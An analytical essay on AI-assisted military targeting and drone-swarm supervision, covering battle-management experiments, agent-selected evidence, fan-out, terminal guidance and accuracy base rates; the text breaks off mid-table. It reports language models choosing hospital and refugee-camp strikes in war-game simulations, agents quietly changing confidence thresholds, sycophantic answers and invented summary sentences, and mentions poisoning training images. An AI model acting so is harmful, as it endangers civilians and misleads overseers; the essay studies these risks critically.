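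In the second experiment, that summer, seven teams wrote tools for weapon-target pairing, which means finding the best available weapon for an already identified target. The tools took less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The department describes their accuracy as on par with human performance and says that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

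A general involved in the project was less impressed by the quality of the software's plans. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the ten would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. He attributed them partly to developers having only two weeks to write the tools, and expected later versions to do better.

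The two accounts are compatible because the same error rate can produce different numbers of errors. At 70% validity, a batch of 6,000 solutions contains 1,800 bad ones, while a human team with the same error rate that writes three plans produces about one. No one will read 300 solutions per problem, so the tools also ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). But a program that failed to account for the clouds when writing a plan may well make the same mistake when ranking it.

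For the third experiment, seven teams built tools that wrote whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software needed less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The organisers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. One initially sceptical lieutenant who took part called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

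If trained people under pressure produce unworkable plans half the time, insisting on doing everything by hand has drawbacks too. But the 97% belongs to the best of the systems, and Henley gives no figure for the others, so comparing it with typical human performance is unfair. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for the software in the previous experiment, and staff had to add closed airfields and delays by hand.

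All three experiments were about what to do with something on the battlefield. The published results measure the speed, number and validity of the answers, but not whether the truck was actually a weapons transport.

In 2026 the Air Force moved on to linking several tools in a two-week experiment called MASH. *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (Henley) describes MASH as a way to speed up the kill chain, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions did get faster. The share of valid outputs matters more when tools are linked. If three tools in a row are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time.

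The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, also defines the loop terms in an unusual way. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he explains that a human in the loop helps to create the decision. With a human on the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations, then sorts and ranks them, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Most people would call both arrangements "in the loop", since a person still authorises the action. Ohlund's distinction is useful because it separates an officer who helped to form a plan from one who chooses among the computer's recommendations.

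### When software chooses what to look up

Until recently, people had to decide in advance what a system that proposes targets would look for. Programmers could set it to raise an alert when a vehicle crossed a line, or to ask a person whenever a score fell below 0.9. A commander who wanted to find something else had to wait for new software or have people look for it.

A language-model agent is more flexible. It connects a large language model to tools such as databases, search programs and sometimes sensors or drones. The model takes a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it assesses that the goal is met. The agent also keeps a memory of earlier steps. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. Although nobody has programmed the agent to find hostages, it searches the available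 feeds, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and gives a probable answer with its reasoning.

The Pentagon wants such systems. Davidovic cites its January 2026 AI strategy, which calls for agents in battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She also cites a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct many autonomous vehicles in plain language. She says it is uncertain how far such uses have progressed in practice.

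Suppose an officer tells an agent to find the vehicles supplying the rocket teams. The agent looks up past launch sites, then phone records, then road cameras, and finds that a truck has stopped near two of the sites. It doesn't look up the dates of the local vegetable market, which might explain the stops, because no step in its plan calls for it. The officer can open every source listed under the recommendation and find that each is accurate, but the screen doesn't show that the agent never checked the market dates.

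The agent must also interpret the order, for example by deciding whether the driver has "supplied" the rocket teams if he sold them a sack of onions. With older software, someone would have had to write down a definition of "supplying", and a lawyer could have read it before the system went into use. An agent forms its definition while it runs, and may form a different one the next day. Its memory can also change the standard of proof. Davidovic imagines an agent that misjudged the colour of an enemy vehicle in the shade of trees, and therefore accepts a lower confidence the next time it meets the same conditions. That might be sensible, but an officer who believes the system always asks for help when its confidence is below 0.9 would now be wrong.

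### Does this displace human judgement?

Davidovic, who works at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that agents of this kind make human judgement ineffectual in the parts of the kill chain where they operate. She expects most people in the debate to accept that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of the explanation of why one target was struck and not another, whatever its purpose. That explanation usually depends on which data the intelligence analysis included, what it discarded and how it resolved conflicts in the data. If an agent does that work and also interprets the commander's intentions, human judgement no longer explains the outcome, even if a person gives final approval.

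She compares the person who signs to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that the accused was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor charges him in good faith. To understand why an innocent man ended up in court, we would look at what the officer left out and would hardly consider who signed the charging papers.

Davidovic considers the reply that people design and test the agent, but thinks its changing plans and memory put too much distance between their intentions and any particular strike. People could also monitor the agent while it works, but only another AI could keep up. The person watching that second AI would be judging whether the software was behaving properly, not whether the truck is a target. Davidovic concludes that some uses of agents, particularly for data fusion and battle management in lethal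 operations, can't be justified for the foreseeable future. She thinks a ban is unrealistic and asks instead for better testing, technical safeguards, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and an end to treating a nominal sign-off as protection.

Human staff also select evidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the targeting staff in Iraq in 2003 at 2,000 people, and a commander saw only what those staff passed up. Davidovic would presumably answer that these people were exercising human judgement and could explain it when asked. That is a good answer on responsibility but a weaker one on safety, because a tired analyst can leave out evidence that would clear a target as easily as an AI agent can.

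The prosecutor can also ask the accused where he was, without repeating the whole investigation or monitoring the police officer's every move. Major Holm did something similar with her analyst and her linguist. Their checks would have worked equally well if an agent had nominated the truck after a thousand steps that she could never have followed. Monitoring an agent's reasoning in real time may be impossible, but a person can often still check its conclusion. If the checks had contradicted the label, there would probably have been no strike, so Holm's judgement is part of the explanation and her approval meets Davidovic's own minimum.

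Limits on the agent's task can make that check easier. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give language models deliberately narrow roles, such as preparing versions of documents that are safe to share with allies. The Air Force team has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out which decisions to assign to people and which to machines. For the truck, a force could let an agent translate messages and collect records but forbid it to change the confidence threshold or discard a conflicting source. Ordinary code could then block any nomination that lacks the raw video, the date of each record or a fresh search of the no-strike list.

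Davidovic objects that a language model would still have to interpret the rules about when to consult a person. This is true of an instruction such as "ask if you are unsure", but not of a program outside the model that counts attachments and refuses to forward an incomplete file. Davidovic herself recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. However, a program that counts attachments can check whether a video is attached but not whether it shows the right truck, so a person still has to watch it.

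Getting armies to use Holm's method is the harder problem, because it takes an analyst, a linguist and fourteen minutes, and armies buy these systems largely to save staff and time. An agent that has to wait for a linguist will look like a poor investment compared with one that doesn't. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to cut staff and time too far, and that staff may stop checking because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

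Davidovic's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers every agent that fuses data, but it is probably right about an agent that selects all the evidence an officer sees. Neither position is based on an experiment. Her paper is a philosophical argument and, as of its April 2026 version, a preprint without peer review, while the published DASH results cover how quickly people and software can produce workable plans. Researchers could test the question more directly by planting false identifications in an agent's proposals, giving some officers the raw material and others only the summary, and counting how many of the false ones each group refused.

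## How one operator tasks and supervises many drones

Major Holm could spend fourteen minutes on her checks because a drone stayed over the barn the whole time. Somebody had to decide to keep it there and have another drone take over what it had been watching before. A pilot with one drone makes such decisions alone, but with forty drones, software has to make most of them, while the person in charge sets goals, watches for problems and steps in when needed. Researchers call this supervisory control.

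One person per drone is still normal, though an army short of soldiers has an obvious reason to change that. American civil rules require a waiver for one person to fly several small drones at once, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave at least one operator per aircraft as the military baseline in 2019, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical work. Small units in Ukraine also usually give each drone its own operator, because flying and watching several at once is too demanding to sustain, according to *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026). In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry, but people still steered the machines by remote control, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

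### From an order to a flight

Suppose Holm has a dozen drones and orders them to keep the barn in view, search the farm road for other trucks, stay out of the village and finish before dark. Software splits the order into tasks a drone can perform, such as circling a building or following six kilometres of road. It then assigns a drone to each task and plans the routes. When a battery runs low or a drone crashes, the software repeats whichever of these steps are needed.

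OFFSET, a DARPA programme, tried to let one person direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives one of the best public descriptions of such a system, the version built by a team under the defence company Raytheon BBN. Before the mission, planners write a plan made up of "tactics", such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. The commander starts each phase of the plan and can also issue single tactics at any time.

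A central program, the dispatcher, then turns each tactic into instructions for particular vehicles. Surveying the outside of a building, for example, takes several drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera. The commander can name the vehicles or let the dispatcher pick suitable ones near the building. Each drone plans its own route around obstacles, and a fresh drone can automatically replace one with a low battery. Drones that block each other's way first try to resolve the conflict themselves. If they can't, the commander can order a "nudge", which moves a drone, for example by making it climb, and then has it look for a new route.

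In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it. The comparison slightly overstates how easily a commander could adjust a plan with the software. One commander said there was no real way to amend a mission plan when new intelligence arrived, so they dealt with surprises by issuing extra tactics. The same commander found that running a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety at the start, because one wrong signal could have very bad consequences.

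Automatically replacing drones is convenient, but it can weaken the evidence for a strike. If the drone over the barn leaves to change its battery and the next one arrives a minute later, the truck might have left and been replaced by another. The planning software treats the task "watch the barn" as uninterrupted, but Holm needs to know that no drone was watching for that minute.

### Which drone goes where

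Assigning drones to tasks, such as filming a barn or a bridge, usually means giving every possible pairing of drone and task a score and looking for the plan with the lowest total score.

| | Task 1 (barn) | Task 2 (bridge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone A | 2 | 4 |
| Drone B | 3 | 9 |

The best plan sends drone A to the bridge and drone B to the barn, for a total score of 4 + 3 = 7, where lower is better. Sending A to the barn gives the lowest single score, 2, but leaves B with the bridge at 9, for a total of 11. Drone A is better than B at both tasks, but it is more useful at the bridge, where B would do worst.

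Two drones can be matched to two tasks in only two ways, but ten drones can be matched to ten tasks in more than 3.6 million. Standard algorithms can find the best plan without listing them all. A person reviewing the chosen plan can check that every task has a drone and that no route crosses the village, but has little chance of telling whether a better plan exists.

The costs themselves are harder to check, because they usually combine several things, such as flying time, battery use and the risk of losing the drone, each with its own weight. Suppose that drone B could reach the bridge in 3 minutes, and that the other 6 points are a penalty for passing an enemy air-defence site. If whoever set that penalty had chosen 1 instead, the cost of sending B to the bridge would be only 4, and the plan that used to cost 11 would cost 6 and be chosen. In both cases Holm would see two lines on a map,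 and she couldn't tell from them that the choice of plan depended on how heavily a programmer had weighted the risk of losing a drone.

Holm may also care about something the costs leave out. If B has the worse camera, the plan with a cost of 7 gives her the worse picture of the truck she has to identify. A list of weights probably wouldn't help her much during a mission. It would be more useful to show her the runner-up, which sends A to the barn and B to the bridge, and to explain that it is four points worse because B would pass the air-defence site. She could then decide that a good look at the truck is worth the risk to the drone.

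The OFFSET commanders' swarm mixed real and simulated drones, which the dispatcher treated as interchangeable. One commander was told to launch only simulated drones from the staging area, because a real one taking off by mistake could have endangered the safety staff. The dispatcher could not make that distinction, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, and described this as one of the situations that felt like overload.

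### How many drones one person can handle

The number of drones or robots that one operator can handle before performance falls is known as fan-out. A common formula estimates it from two times:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone works well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can serve three others while it works, for a total of 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 drones.

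This assumes that the operator can start on the next drone at once. The operator may first have to notice the alert, wait for the video to load and remember what the drone was doing. If these delays add 30 seconds to each interaction, the result is 90 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can manage two drones. A slow video feed can therefore halve the number of drones one operator can manage, without any change to the drones.

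Measured limits on how many robots one person can usefully control vary a lot. In early experiments by Olson and Wood, people assigned goals to simulated robots searching an area, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which recounts this work, found no such plateau in other tasks. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider a universal number impractical because the limit depends so much on the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

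*FleetScape* (2026), a study of mixed-reality controls for inspection drones, found in trial runs that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Operators needed about 38 seconds to take manual control after a collision warning or loss of GPS, including 5 seconds to work out what was happening. If every interruption took that long, dividing 263 by 38 would give an estimate of about seven drones per operator. But some interruptions were for other tasks, such as launching a recharged drone. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

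Fan-out measures how many drones a person can keep working, not how many targets that person can judge. A force can raise it by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time. In the first example, cutting interaction time from 30 seconds to 10 raises fan-out from four drones to ten. This is an improvement if the operator had spent the other 20 seconds on clumsy menus, but if they had spent them looking at the video, they now supervise six more drones with less time to look at what each one shows.

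The formula also fails when one drone finds something important. If Holm has four drones and spends fourteen minutes on the truck, the other three use up their 90 seconds and then go more than twelve minutes without attention. Either somebody else has to look after them, they have to wait, or Holm has to hurry.

The size of the fleet may also change during a mission. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect on 34 people recruited online, who watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour. When the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. However, people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same, apparently because the effort of watching the larger swarm lingered. After changes of eight, accuracy fell when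 the swarm had grown and improved when it had shrunk.

Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that this was a test of attention and not a realistic job, since software could easily report a missing drone. The result is still some reason not to hand an operator eight of a colleague's drones at once, particularly in the middle of a check.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" Their evidence comes from the last OFFSET field exercise, held in November 2021 at a mock town on an American army base. The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. On a day when official visitors watched, the team had 91 real vehicles ready and later added simulated ones. The commander had deployed 103 different vehicles by the end of the shift.

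The researchers collected workload data on twelve shifts. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. Every five seconds, the researchers combined the estimates into a score, and 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the researchers also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

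Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. The share was 16% during the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and about 5% during the rest of that shift.

The longest overload of the exercise lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, when almost nothing was flying. The communications network had failed, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the system. The number of robots is therefore a poor guide to how hard the job will be at a given moment, since a few malfunctioning robots may be harder to manage than a hundred working ones.

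The 3% figure is only a rough guide. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Watching probably grows more than any other part of the job as the number of robots increases, and one commander rated it the largest part of the load. However, stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload, so the true share could be higher or lower.

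Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. One of them also said they were "flying blind" at one point, when the position data fell half a minute or more behind and they kept giving orders even though they knew the system did not have the robots' accurate positions.

For the approval of strikes, the biggest limitation is that the robots recognised things by reading printed tags. DARPA had put these tags, which were similar to QR codes, around the town to stand for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives and so on. The software looked up each tag's meaning in a table. If the robot read the tag correctly, there was nothing left to identify, so the commander never had to decide whether a crate held rockets or food. Adams and colleagues expect that real image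 recognition would produce false identifications and might add to the workload, but say they can only guess at the true effect.

The commander also did not normally watch live video. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept dropping out of contact. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can send a hundred robots around a town and keep most of them busy, but it does little to show that this person could also check what the robots find.

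Other people supported the "single human" by changing batteries, watching for safety, running the dispatcher and relaying messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which split its work into five roles. Among them, a swarm commander followed the situation without giving orders to the robots, a swarm operator turned the plan into tactics, and a health engineer looked after the network and any machine that malfunctioned.

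This may be a better arrangement for armed drones, because someone like Holm could concentrate on the truck while a colleague dealt with blocked drones and flat batteries. But it needs more people per swarm, which makes it less attractive to an army that wants swarms so it can reduce staffing.

### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants to make swarms easier to command. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, opened the $100 million contest that Davidovic mentions and gave companies twelve days to apply. DIU (2026) asks for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by many kinds of vehicle. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the aim is to let any member of the armed forces give orders in plain English, so that each drone no longer needs a specially trained pilot.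 Defense One (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the autonomous warfare group, telling vendors that people should command by stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

Krishnan and Ting describe one way for an operator to control several drones, using three pieces of software. Suppose an operator selects three drones and says "follow the red sedan". A language model turns the sentence into commands from a short fixed list. A second model, which handles both images and text, finds the car in a drone's video and draws a box around it. A planning program then gives each drone its own position. In the version that Krishnan and Ting built in 2014, drones sent to the same point would have collided, so the software moved each one by a small random distance.

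The operator can inspect the result of each step before anything reaches the drones. Krishnan and Ting prefer this to a single model that does everything, because if the drones follow the wrong car, the operator can tell whether the software misinterpreted the words, picked out the wrong car or put the drones in the wrong places. They accept that the steps take time and that errors carry over, so if the second model draws its box around the wrong red car, the planner will place three drones around that car.

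Their paper is a proposal and reports no test results. The confirmations also take up interaction time, which limits how many drones one operator can handle under the fan-out formula. Three confirmations of ten seconds each would use up the whole 30-second interaction in the earlier example. An operator with many drones will be tempted to click through them.

Orders given in ordinary sentences also leave out which instruction takes priority when two conflict. Holm has told her drones to keep the truck in view and to stay out of the village. If the truck drives into the village, they can't do both. If she had filled in a form with a field for priorities, she would have had to choose. With a spoken order, the software has to choose, perhaps using a weight much like the penalty for passing the air-defence site. General Donovan's list includes priorities, but a tired officer may not think to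 state them for a case that hasn't happened yet.

A sensible safeguard would have the software show how it has interpreted the order, including what the drones will do if the truck reaches the first house. Holm could correct the interpretation in a few seconds, but this safeguard would only cover conflicts the software had found.

### When the link is cut

All of this supervision depends on a radio link. In CODE, an earlier DARPA programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, and some trials took place with communications offline, according to *GURU*. The aircraft then had to work from the commander's earlier instructions. Drones in Ukraine lose their radio links all the time, because both sides jam the signals and hills and buildings block them.

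The link between operator and drone is most likely to fail close to the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap attack drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time.

Terminal guidance is meant to solve this problem. With VGI-9, a widely used system, the pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on a video feed with an enlarged section in the corner. After confirming the target by eye, the pilot activates the lock, and the drone tracks the selected point and flies into it without further input. A competing module from the company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flips one switch, a red square appears around the target, and the software takes over.

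People whom CSIS interviewed in the Ukrainian military and in drone companies put the success rate with such guidance at 70 to 80%. Some of them sell the systems, and the figure does not come from a controlled test. It also measures only whether drones get through, so a drone that hit the wrong truck would count as a success.

Until the drone locks onto a target, the operator has as much control as any drone pilot, limited by what the video shows. Many of these drones still send low-resolution analogue video, which can arrive two or three seconds late. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

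After a VGI-9 drone locks onto a target, its pilot can still make small corrections with the control stick as long as the link holds, for example to hit a weaker part of a tank. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can generally override the automatic functions. Once jamming cuts the link, the operator can neither correct the drone's course nor override it, so the drone will continue its attack even if children climb onto the targeted truck.

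Better recognition software can lengthen the time between the last human decision and impact. According to CSIS, the distance at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, 1 kilometre in 50 seconds and 2 kilometres in 100 seconds. The military reason for locking on from further away is to keep the drone clear of the jammer until the operator has decided. But the operator may then make the last decision up to 100 seconds before impact instead of 15, when the target is smaller on the screen.

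Terminal guidance is still subject to human control, because an operator who properly identifies a tank before locking on has made a real decision about it. The concern is greater when the situation can change within a minute or the first look was poor. CSIS describes the precision as a "reasonable impact radius", good enough to hit a tank or a trench but not always a particular part of it. That may be acceptable in a field but not next to a farmhouse.

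The operator's decisions before the link fails also matter a great deal. VGI-9 has a cruise control mode for when jamming begins before the pilot has found a target. The drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area, and the pilot can then take over again and look for a target. The pilot loses time but still chooses what to attack. The Ukrainian company ZIR, by contrast, is working towards drones that can find and attack targets by themselves. The operator would choose a zone for a mission loaded in advance, and the software would search it without communications and choose what to attack.

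As of 2024, such systems were rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions that year, out of nearly two million, and CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves. The share of drones with AI functions has probably grown since, because the modules are cheap and soldiers can learn to use them in a day or less.

Terminal guidance also lets one person use more drones, because a locked drone needs no further attention and the operator can turn to the next one. Holm could lock four drones onto four trucks in two minutes. If her linguist then told her that one of the drivers was talking about onions, she could stop the drone locked onto that truck only if it still had a link.

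## How often the proposals are wrong

If one of Holm's four locked drones is heading for a truck full of onions, that kind of mistake could be rare or common, depending on how many of the trucks the software flags are actually carrying rockets. A developer may report that the software is "95% accurate", but that figure isn't enough to work this out, because it takes no account of how many farm trucks there are for every rocket truck.

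### What "95% accurate" leaves out

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a system flags. Specificity is the share of other objects that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, which is what an officer reviewing a proposal needs to know.

Suppose software scans 10,000 objects in a district, of which 100 are military. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%.

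| | Military | Not military | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged objects are military, so the positive predictive value is about 15%. The software still classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, so its developer could honestly call it 95% accurate, although a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

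If p is the share of all objects that are military, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

In a stretch of sea where half the objects are enemy ships, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 95%, because there are far fewer harmless objects to mistake for targets. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a wartime version of this argument. If commercial ships have had time to leave an area, the US military may accept software that can detect a ship but not identify it. (Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book on Project Maven, and much of what the public knows about its performance comes from her.) The argument is reasonable for that patch of sea, provided no fishing boat has stayed behind. On the farm road, the same software would still have a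 positive predictive value of 15%.

A force can make the software stricter. If this raises specificity to 99% and lowers sensitivity to 70%, the system flags 70 military objects and 99 others, so the positive predictive value rises to 41%. It also misses 30 military objects instead of 10. A commander whose troops are under rocket fire may not accept the extra misses, but they are probably worth accepting when the targets are next to a village.

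A second check helps more if it is independent. Suppose an analyst with the same sensitivity and specificity as the software examines all 585 flagged objects without knowing how the software classified them. About 81 of the 90 real targets and 25 of the 495 false ones will pass, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining objects will be military. If the second check is another drone with the same recognition software, all 495 false targets may pass again.

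### Five stages in a row

Identifying the object is only part of a proposal. Suppose software must identify a truck, merge the sensor readings, link the truck to the right records, translate the driver's messages and calculate the target's coordinates. If each of these five steps is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Real errors often share a cause, such as a bad picture or a wrong record. This doesn't necessarily lower the share of proposals that are entirely correct. If every stage fails on the same few proposals, as many as 95% of all proposals could be free of mistakes, compared with only 75% if no two mistakes fall on the same proposal. But a shared cause makes cross-checks less useful and can concentrate the mistakes on particular days.

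Suppose it snows one day in ten, and each of the system's five stages is right 99% of the time in clear weather but only 60% of the time in snow. Each stage is then right about 95% of the time on average. About 95% of proposals get through all five stages without a mistake on a clear day, but only 8% do on a snowy day. An officer who had used the system only in clear weather would have good reason to trust it on the first snowy day, even though about 92% of that day's proposals would contain a mistake.

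### The public figure for Maven

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. In the version on the news platform Nordot, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and fell to 30% in snow. Military Times describes these as Pentagon data on identifying objects in general, with a rate below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because software that recognises 60% of tanks may do better or worse with trucks.

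If the 60% is a sensitivity (the share of real tanks identified), as the wording about tanks suggests, an officer still can't use it alone to judge how much to trust a proposal. In a district with 100 tanks among 10,000 objects, 86% of the objects flagged as tanks would be tanks if the software wrongly flagged one harmless object in a thousand, and 11% would be if it wrongly flagged one in twenty. The reported figures don't include a false-alarm rate for the software or for the soldiers.

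The accuracy figure for Maven is also old, and the current software could be much better. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 Army exercise in which software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, people confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure, and Military Times was still quoting the old one during the 2026 war with Iran.

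Earlier results were worse. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the period after its first deployment in Somalia (a positive predictive value below 50%). In 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence scores were 90%. An officer who took those scores literally would have expected one in ten proposals to be wrong, when the actual number was seven or eight. Simpson blamed the training data.

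### Where the mistakes come from

Camouflage mainly makes automatic targeting systems miss real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. He thinks automatic targeting works better against large offensives, in which the attackers aren't hiding.

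An enemy can also cause false alarms on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, cites an experiment in which pieces of tape on a stop sign led recognition software to classify it, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign. The same method could make software mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher. An enemy with access to the training images could train the software to mislabel a whole class of vehicles. A person would often notice the tape, but tampering with the training images would be much harder to detect because the software would otherwise work normally.

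Bad weather spoils the picture before it reaches the software. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could sometimes stop the software from tracking a ship. She also says that in Somalia the software analyzed each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off. Analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using it.

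The flicker also shows why it matters whether an error rate counts frames or objects. Suppose software wrongly marks a harmless object in one frame out of a thousand. At 25 frames a second, 40 seconds of video contain a thousand frames, so if the errors were independent, the object would have a 63% chance of being marked at least once in that time. A developer could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame even though an operator would see most harmless objects flagged within a minute. Software can reduce these false alarms by requiring several detections in a row, but that doesn't help if it misidentifies the object in every frame.

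Unfamiliar surroundings cause some of the largest drops in performance. According to Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), developers had first trained some of Maven's early models to recognise objects such as wedding cakes and bridal veils. On the battlefield, they mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. Later training data came largely from Afghanistan and the Middle East, and when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the software wasn't adapted to snow or tanks. So American staff collected new satellite pictures, including some of the Russian column heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the models overnight.

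Retraining evidently helped, but a force has to know that it needs to retrain. R&D World gives results for an image detector that its developers tested first on familiar data and then on new data. Its precision, the share of flagged objects that were real, fell from 94% to 80%. Its recall, the share of real objects that it flagged, fell from 85% to 14%. Someone who saw only the flagged objects would notice that a few more of them were wrong, but not that the detector was now missing six out of seven real ones.

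Some mistakes come from outdated records rather than faulty recognition. The American missile that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 was apparently aimed using an outdated record. Better building-recognition software would not have helped if it had only confirmed that a building stood at those coordinates.

Mistranslation is harder to measure. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, the words "launching soon" in an automatic translation set off an emergency procedure, though the sender might have meant either a rocket or a market stall. Airwars says language models handle dialect and context poorly, but its story gives no error rates. A translation program could have a high average score and still be unreliable in the district in the story if most of its test sentences were in the standard language.

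Language models can also produce text that has no basis in any source. If a model summarises forty reports about the barn and adds an invented sentence about a rocket crew, that sentence may read just like the accurate ones. An officer can check an image label against the image, but to catch an invented sentence someone has to search the reports for its source. Manson adds that chatbots tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks "Is this truck supplying the rocket teams?" may therefore be more likely to be told that it is than one who asks what the truck has been doing.

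### Choosing a hospital

A language model can also propose a target it shouldn't even when the target is labelled correctly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were measures short of a strike, such as diplomatic messages and cyber operations. The other 15 were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on dual-use targets such as a power plant, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

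Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

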